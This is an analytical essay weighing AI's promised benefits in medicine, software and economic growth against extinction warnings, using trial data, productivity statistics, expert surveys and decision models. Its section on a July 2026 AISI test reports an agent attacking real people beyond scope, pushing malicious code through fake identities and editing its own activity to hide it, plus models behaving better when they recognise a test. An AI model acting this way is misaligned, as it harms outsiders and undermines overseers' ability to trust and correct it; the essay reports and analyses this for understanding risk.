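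A clearer case is rentosertib, a drug for which Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in 71 people with a fatal scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each of the four groups had fewer than 20 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

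*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of these drugs passed Phase 1, but only about 40 percent passed Phase 2, where the sample was very small. AIAIAI.FYI gives the usual rates as about 70 percent for Phase 1, 33 percent for Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent for Phase 3, the large trials before approval. At those rates, six or seven drugs in every hundred get through all three phases. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, about eight would.

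### More code than software

Programmers have taken up AI faster than almost any other profession. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes, or pull requests, per developer doubled. The share that the firm later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall.

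This is a large gain, but the firm had made output a target, and a developer told to double the number of changes can split one change into two. The study also covers only one company, whose managers wanted the policy to succeed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how much of AI's effect on coding reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

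Making software involves deciding what to build, writing the code, reviewing and testing it, and persuading people to use it. If AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the next step. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since a company's internal software has no public downloads and an update may improve a program without winning new users. Even so, treating the 180 percent as society's gain would overstate that gain several times over.

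### What the official statistics can show

If AI were already transforming the economy, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported that productivity outside farming was 1.9 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, slightly below the average annual growth of about 2.1 percent since 1947. Growth in that quarter alone was reported at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but quarterly figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them, so the comparison over a year is the better guide.

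Those figures end in September 2025, before the systems behind the Riemann proof and the ART search arrived, so they don't measure those systems' effects. But they are evidence against any claim that earlier chatbots had already transformed the American economy.

Supporters of the promises have a reasonable explanation for the delay. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that a major new technology can lower measured productivity at first. Firms spend time retraining staff and reorganising work, and the statistics count the cost straight away but miss most of what the firms are building. Productivity then rises when the investment begins to produce returns. This has probably happened with earlier technologies, but an advocate who uses this explanation without saying when the rise should come can explain away any disappointing figure.

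### Why forecasts of growth differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known modest forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). For total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, he used a simple rule:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy's costs. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Two experiments, on writing and on customer support, suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, the total saving per task is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a saving of about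 0.7 percent of the economy's costs over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought that even this was probably too high, since the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

By the same rule, AI would need to have much larger effects to reach the British government's upper limit of 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16 percent over a decade. It would have to affect roughly half of all tasks and save about a third of their cost.

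Other economists have modelled growth far beyond either figure. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, found it plausible that the world economy will grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point this century. At that rate, the economy doubles in less than three years.

In ordinary models of growth, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many people to use them. If AI and robots could do every job, an economy could build workers as it now builds machines, and use what they produce to build more. Suppose £1 of chips, robots and power plants produced £1 of output a year, owners reinvested 40p of it, and 10p worth of equipment wore out. The stock of equipment and its output would then grow by 30 percent a year. Rich countries today have only about 30p of annual output for each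 £1 of capital, so the example assumes much more productive machines and much more saving. If AI also took over research, the machines would keep improving and growth could accelerate.

The gap between the two forecasts comes mainly from the share of tasks that AI can do. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks for nothing, the gain would be less than 5 percent. To see what happens with larger shares, suppose that the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and that AI does a share *s* of the work at no cost while people move to the rest. Output per worker can then rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level:

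| Share of work that AI does | Highest possible output per worker |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 times today's |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |
| 100 percent | no limit from labour |

Increasing the share of tasks that AI can do from 90 to 99 percent matters far more for economic growth than increasing it from zero to 50. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that this is because growth is held back by work that is essential and hard to improve. Anyone who predicts explosive growth therefore has to argue that AI will eventually do nearly everything, including physical work, or that people can find substitutes for whatever it cannot do. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the main objections, including regulation and these bottlenecks. They found explosive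 growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it unwarranted.

These forecasts were all made before 2025, and parts of them are now out of date. Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034, so his total could still prove right, but his inputs now look low for programming. If pull requests are a fair measure of output, doubling them halves the labour each one takes, whereas he assumed a saving of 27 percent. He also left out major scientific discoveries by AI because he did not expect them to matter within ten years, and the Riemann proof makes that omission harder to defend. However, software releases have risen only slightly, which supports his caution about adding up savings on single tasks.

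More optimistic forecasters have not been proved right either. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could add 7 percent to world output over ten years and, once firms had widely adopted it, about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Productivity grew 1.9 percent in the year to September 2025, which shows no such increase, though the bank could say that firms had not yet widely adopted AI. No large economy has come near explosive growth of 30 percent a year. But Davidson's forecast runs to the end of the century and depends on AI that can do nearly all human work, so a few years of ordinary growth are only weak evidence against it.

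### Fifty years of biology in five

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, counted from when powerful AI exists. Current systems meet part of his definition of powerful AI. They can prove a famous theorem, and in the ART search about 950 copies worked for 21 hours. But the definition also requires AI to outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and nobody has shown that it does, so on a strict reading the 5 to 10 years have not begun.

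The mechanism behind it is easier to check. Amodei expected AI to raise the rate of major discoveries about tenfold, from roughly one a year. Anthropic put forward ART as the candidate in an announcement that linked to his essay, but ART has no known use. For comparison, scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR in 2023, 36 years later. If ART were equally important and progress were ten times as fast, a medicine based on it should arrive in the spring of 2030.

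AI has sped up some steps in developing drugs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that designing a protein to latch tightly onto a chosen target, as many drugs do, used to take months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Anthropic's claim that its model made parts of drug design "around ten times" faster. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins Claude designed, so the results are better evidence than Anthropic's own tests would be. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that such testing still takes weeks, regardless of the software used.

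Making one step of drug development ten times faster speeds up the whole process by less than that. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, including two to find and design the molecule. If AI cuts those two years by 90 percent, the total falls to 10.2 years, and drugs arrive about 18 percent faster.

Amodei anticipated this objection, and argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs have only small effects, which take many patients and a long time to detect. A drug that works very well can pass quickly, as the covid vaccines did in under a year. But those trials took place in a pandemic, when thousands of volunteers were exposed to the virus within weeks. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia have to wait for people to grow old, however well the drug works.

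His forecast for cancer also goes beyond his own evidence. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, the rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. Even if AI made a century of such progress possible in ten years, the decline would be smaller than the 95 percent he predicts. His forecast therefore depends on AI finding better treatments than a century of ordinary research would, and finding them sooner.

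### From useful tools to the end of disease

The Swedish trial adds little support for the promise that AI will one day end most disease. We would expect even a useful but limited technology to read scans well, so the trial would probably have come out much the same whether or not the promise is true. The Riemann proof adds more support, because someone who thought AI could only recombine existing knowledge would not have expected it. The proof makes superhuman research in other fields more likely, but it provides no evidence about how quickly factories, hospitals and laboratories can use the results.

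A better test of the medical promise is the pass rate in Phase 2, where drugs often fail because scientists have misunderstood the disease. The usual rate is 33 percent. If AI-designed drugs passed twice as often over a hundred or more trials, that would be good evidence that AI can model human biology better than researchers can. The ten or so drugs that Jayatunga and colleagues could count are too few to show whether this is happening.

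If material abundance came, it would show up in prices and growth rates, but Andreessen doesn't say by when. The promise of a 150-year life is the hardest to test. The longest life on record is 122 years, and a person who is 80 today would not turn 150 until 2096. Researchers might see the signs of ageing slow in patients long before then, but they would still have to assume that the effect continues to ages decades beyond any on record.

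## How much evidence is there for the extinction warnings?

Human extinction, like a 150-year human life, has never happened, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it. But the warnings depend on a series of steps, some of which researchers can already test. Very capable AI systems would have to be developed and pursue goals that people did not want, people would have to fail to correct them, and the result would have to kill everyone.

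In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) approach the same steps by describing four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems did arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

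Suppose each story has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, the result is 66 percent. To reach Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 percent, each story would need an almost 99.9 percent chance of failing. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability of extinction without disagreeing much about any single story, and evidence about one story can't settle the overall probability.

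### Does AI speed up AI research?

Many of the warnings assume that AI will help build better AI, which will in turn help build still better AI. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis looked for any system that had kept improving itself without human direction and found none. He reports that experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people conceived every major advance in design between 2023 and 2025.

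El Louadi also argued that research was yielding less for the money. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is poor evidence of a slowdown, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used four broader measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. The faster trend came from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But people devised that method, so the acceleration was not a case of AI improving itself.

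A year later there was better evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

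METR was confident that growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

The estimate has several weaknesses. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The finding covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer or language model can grade, and the messier parts of research may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

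El Louadi's central observation still holds. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. But El Louadi's claim that progress depends entirely on people and money no longer holds.

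Whether this leads to superintelligence depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each generation of models lets researchers work twice as fast. If each generation also takes twice as much work as the last, the interval between generations stays the same. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7. METR measured one doubling, which fits either case.

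In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he called this a naive extrapolation. Better measurements may be hard to get, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

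### An assigned goal and dishonest means

The best-documented case of unwanted AI behaviour comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 attempts, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model.

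In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had made such conduct easier by leaving internet access on, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. None of them broke out of the test environment.

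AISI concluded that the agent did all this to finish the task the testers had set, though nobody wanted it done that way. This partly fits a thesis called instrumental convergence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes it as the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. One of the paper's examples is an old thought experiment in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

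In November 2026 an AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without taking over anything. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, which concerns a far more powerful system, but it shows that a hard goal does not always lead an AI to grab resources. The July test shows that a much smaller goal can lead to sustained deception.

AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation to examine whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting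 incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

These results are evidence that AI agents won't always stay within the limits their users have in mind. They are weaker evidence for the kind of goal that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, one that a system keeps across many tasks and against its makers' wishes, because agents would probably behave in much the same way if training merely rewarded them for finishing tasks by any means.

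### How well correction has worked so far

In July, people did correct the problem. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm. But the conduct had begun three days before the alarm, which came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

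Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, and they more often stated that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An improvement from training would mean developers are learning to correct their models. But if the models attacked less because they were aware of the test, they may behave worse when they take a situation to be real, and good test results would be weak evidence of safety.

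All of this evidence concerns systems that people can still switch off. The warnings are about a system that could resist correction, and nobody can safely build one to test them. Researchers can study weaker or simulated systems, but they still have to argue that the results would apply to such a system. The warnings are therefore speculative in the sense that they can't be fully tested in advance.

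### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

There is no similar evidence for the fatal step. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, although it said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A later system that escaped control would still have to kill people everywhere, including those who fought back or lived in remote places. It might also need people to run its power stations and chip factories, at least until robots could.

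A system might instead take control and leave people alive, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The argument that a system would kill everyone rests on reasoning about what a far more capable opponent could do, illustrated by scenarios such as the fictional one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reasoning may be right, but no experiment supports it the way the July test supports claims about deception.

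People usually picture an AI catastrophe as an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this a decisive risk. She contrasts it with an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, AI-made propaganda might erode trust in a country's elections while automated attacks damage its banks and power grids. A war or drought that the country would once have survived could then make it collapse.

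The accumulative version starts from better evidence, since propaganda, surveillance and cyberattacks have all happened. It also makes today's harms part of the argument about existential risk, whereas critics usually treat them as a rival concern. But harm accumulates only where it happens faster than societies repair it. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them almost any present harm can count as a step towards collapse, and no amount of recovery would show that the danger had passed. A collapse would also probably leave survivors, so her argument supports a warning of existential catastrophe better than a warning of extinction.

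### What 81 papers left out

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academic writers argue for these dangers. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and selected 110 papers to read in full. They excluded 29 of these for not meeting their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

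Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support. Some writers defined AI by its victories over people in games and tests, and others by consciousness or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Many attached numbers to events nobody has observed. One paper put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 0.05 percent if developers relied on agents built from language models, while another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the claims seem more precise than the evidence justifies.

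Their most useful finding is that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that advanced AI would need. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that research gets harder and hardware gains slow down, so claims of runaway growth in machine intelligence would need extraordinary evidence. METR's assessment now provides some evidence on this point, though from only one company.

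The review covers only English-language papers whose main subject is existential risk, and Bareis and colleagues searched for them almost two years before the July test. Much research on AI safety appears in company reports and on websites that the databases don't index. Bareis and colleagues did not examine papers promising abundance, so they can't show that the warnings are worse argued than the promises. They also write that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto, where he treats "existential risk" as a slogan of his opponents.

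### Asking 2,778 researchers

No experiment covers the last step, so people often turn to expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey dates from the autumn of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

The survey asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent then divided 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at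 least a 5 percent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Most researchers, then, were confident of neither doom nor safety. They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress: 35 percent would have felt most optimistic if progress slowed down, 38 percent if it sped up, and 27 percent if it kept its current pace.

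Some answers concerned single steps of the extinction argument. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and 60 percent within thirty years. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one of eleven traits that the median respondent thought less than 50 percent likely to appear in any leading AI system in 2043. Respondents were more pessimistic about correcting AI, since only 20 percent thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI's true reasons for a choice.

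Expertise in AI did not make the respondents good forecasters. They expected AI to take 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. This suggests that researchers in 2023 greatly underestimated how soon some abilities would arrive, although one error doesn't discredit the whole survey or show whether they were also wrong about the consequences.

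### How wording and respondents move the numbers

Grace and colleagues put three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to different groups:

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |

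Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from that cause can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet respondents who read about losing control gave higher probabilities, probably because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. All three versions of the question combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of the answers is an estimate for extinction alone.

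Small changes of wording also affected the dates. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50 percent chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but did not reach the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Question format can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds for other unlikely events.

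Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist answered 3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. The specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried. The superforecasters built their record on questions that resolve within a year or two, which is weak evidence of their accuracy over eight decades.

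At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk about extinction at Harvard University. Their median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent, while AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent to the question from which theirs was adapted. The Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges, whereas the researchers had typed a number, and AI had advanced between the two surveys. People who attend a talk about extinction are also likely to be more worried than average.

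The same problem of self-selection affects the researchers' survey, because only 15 percent of those contacted took part. In the question about five outcomes, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad ones. The share among everyone contacted would be about 6 percent if none of those who didn't respond shared that view, and 91 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where the true share falls between them.

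### Are the hopeful figures any firmer?

Researchers have usually given very good outcomes better odds than very bad ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier survey in which the median probability was 20 percent for an "extremely good" outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. Eleven percent of respondents gave a neutral or bad outcome no chance, which the paper suggests may be overconfidence.

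The hopeful figures are higher but no more reliable. They come from the same people answering the same question about machines that did not exist. Each person's probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, so an error in one figure also distorts the others. If a respondent puts extinction at 5 percent when 20 would be right, their figures for the better outcomes are 15 points too high in total.

The good outcomes are also harder to define than extinction. One researcher may call a cure for cancer extremely good, while another may require Andreessen's abundance, fairly shared, so two people who both answer 20 percent may have quite different outcomes in mind. Whether ordinary people would benefit also depends on politics and economics, in which AI researchers have no special training.

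Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking about events that people could later check. In its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast. To represent extreme growth, it chose an unprecedented rise in the world's energy use, and to represent instability, a higher risk of a disaster on the scale of covid. Both fall far short of utopia or extinction, but people could tell whether they had happened.

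## If both are speculative, should they count equally in a decision?

Before anyone can check the forecasts, governments have to decide how fast AI should develop. Nobody has a reliable probability for extinction or for the end of disease, but the two claims may still deserve different weight. A good decision depends on probability, but also on how much people stand to gain or lose, whether they could undo a mistake, and whose interests count. Two outcomes with the same probability can differ in all of these respects.

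### Jonas and the worse prognosis

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the bad outcome should count for more. He was thinking of nuclear war, ecological ruin and genetic engineering. One of the book's headings is "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", and it ends with a critique of utopian thinking.

Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains why Jonas thought that when forecasts conflict, people should listen to the ones that warn of catastrophe. Modern technology has effects that reach further than people can predict, and Jonas thought research would never remove this uncertainty. He therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine the worst to learn what they must protect. His view allows a person to gamble with their own savings,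 but the existence of humanity must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action", a rule quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

Jonas went well beyond the precautionary principle, which calls for provisional measures that officials adjust as scientists learn more. Guillaume notes that Jonas thought the mere possibility of the worst was enough to justify action. This is possibilistic governance, defended openly as a moral duty. Critics can object that it substitutes the size of the stakes for probability. Guillaume also finds it unclear how a democracy would put Jonas's approach into practice.

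The rule is most convincing when the possible gain is a luxury. Jonas was arguing against the belief that people must improve human life whatever the consequences, and few would risk humanity's existence for cheaper goods. The rule is less convincing when caution also leads to deaths, and it fails when caution could itself end humanity. If only advanced AI could stop an engineered plague that would kill everyone, then building the AI and refusing to build it would both risk humanity's existence, and the rule would forbid both.

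### What a government can learn by waiting

A narrower argument for caution relies on irreversibility. A government that delays AI this year can end the delay next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom the economist Charles Jones cites in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), showed that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if some of its harms are irreversible.

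Imagine a new system with a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of doing damage worth 500. Launching it now has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40, which is better than not launching it at all. But if a year of testing loses 10 in value and shows for certain whether the system is safe, its developers can launch it only if it is safe. The expected value is then 90 − 10 = 80, twice that of launching now.

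If the tests revealed nothing, the year's delay would be a net loss of 10. The less a government can learn by waiting, the lower the option value, which is a problem for people who warn of extinction because nobody can fully test their claim in advance. A delay might still give researchers time to make AI safer, but that is a separate benefit and needs its own evidence.

Delay also causes irreversible harm when people die waiting for a cure. A delay can become permanent by default. New Humanist points out that the EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no expiry clause. A pause with an expiry date would keep more options open, because legislators would have to decide again with newer evidence.

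### Risks on every side

Strong forms of precaution require regulators to restrict an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the rule, taken literally, forbids them all and "leads in no direction at all".

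Sunstein (2005) discusses the insecticide DDT in *Laws of Fear*. Banning it protects birds but removes a way to control the mosquitoes that carry malaria. People who think precaution gives a clear answer are usually looking at only one of the two risks, and Sunstein argues that social influences help determine which one they notice.

Precautions against AI carry risks of their own. In 2024 a group of researchers examined ways of monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models and, according to New Humanist, warned that such controls could "infringe on civil liberties" and entrench authoritarian regimes. Restrictions could also delay medicines. But Sunstein's objection applies equally to Andreessen, who counts only the deaths that delay might cause. The objection shows that decision-makers have to compare the risks, but it doesn't establish which is larger.

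### The price of a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If AI would prevent a share *q* of those deaths, then a delay of *D* years costs:

lives lost = 0.75% × *D* × *q* of the population

If AI would end all death, 60 million people would die during a one-year delay whom it would have saved. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75 percent of 8 billion is also 60 million. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to 6 million deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 points.

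Amodei has proposed a wait of up to 90 days between generations of models, which would do much less harm. Even if it postponed the end of all death by the full 90 days, lowering the risk of extinction by less than 0.2 percentage points would be enough to make up for the lives lost.

The same sum gives an upper limit on how long a delay could be worthwhile. If a delay removed the whole risk of extinction, these would be the longest delays worth having, using the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament:

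| Chance of extinction removed | If AI would end all death | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent | 6 months | 5 years |
| 3 percent | 4 years | 40 years |

The sum counts lives without adjusting for how long they would last. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person. If AI gave each person it saved only ten more years, a death from delay would take away a quarter as many years as a death from extinction, and the break-even point for a one-year delay would fall from 0.75 to about 0.19 percentage points. If AI also restored the old to youth, most of that difference would disappear. The sum also leaves out people who have not been born, and counting them makes extinction far worse.

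The largest omission is whether delay lowers the risk at all. Researchers might use an extra year to find better ways of controlling AI, but a less careful company might use it to catch up. If the risk stays the same, no benefit offsets the lives lost to the delay.

No one has observed how many deaths AI would prevent or how much a delay would lower the risk, and there is no agreed estimate of either. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points should accept it if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, and reject it if AI would prevent half. The calculation can't show which estimate is right, but each side has to state its estimates of both numbers to use it.

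### How much risk is extra income worth?

Many of the promises are about wealth, which a count of deaths can't measure. Jones built a model to compare extra income with the risk of extinction. In the first version, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a small chance that it kills everyone. He asks how long people should keep using it.

The answer depends on how much they value being alive. Americans consume about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year each, and Jones takes a typical value for a year of life to be around $250,000, or about six times as much. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

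yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < 10%

If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent and people should carry on, but if the risk is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks as illustrations. No existing evidence could settle whether the risk is 1 or 2 percent, yet the difference is enough to reverse the decision.

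As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra goods. In the 1 percent case, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

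In a second version, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. Jones also lets AI halve the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | The same growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
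| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because consumption can't lift well-being above a ceiling. Longer lives make a large difference because they and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". So the promises don't deserve equal weight with one another. Material abundance justifies little risk of extinction unless extra goods keep their value unusually well, but a large and credible gain in lifespan could justify much more.

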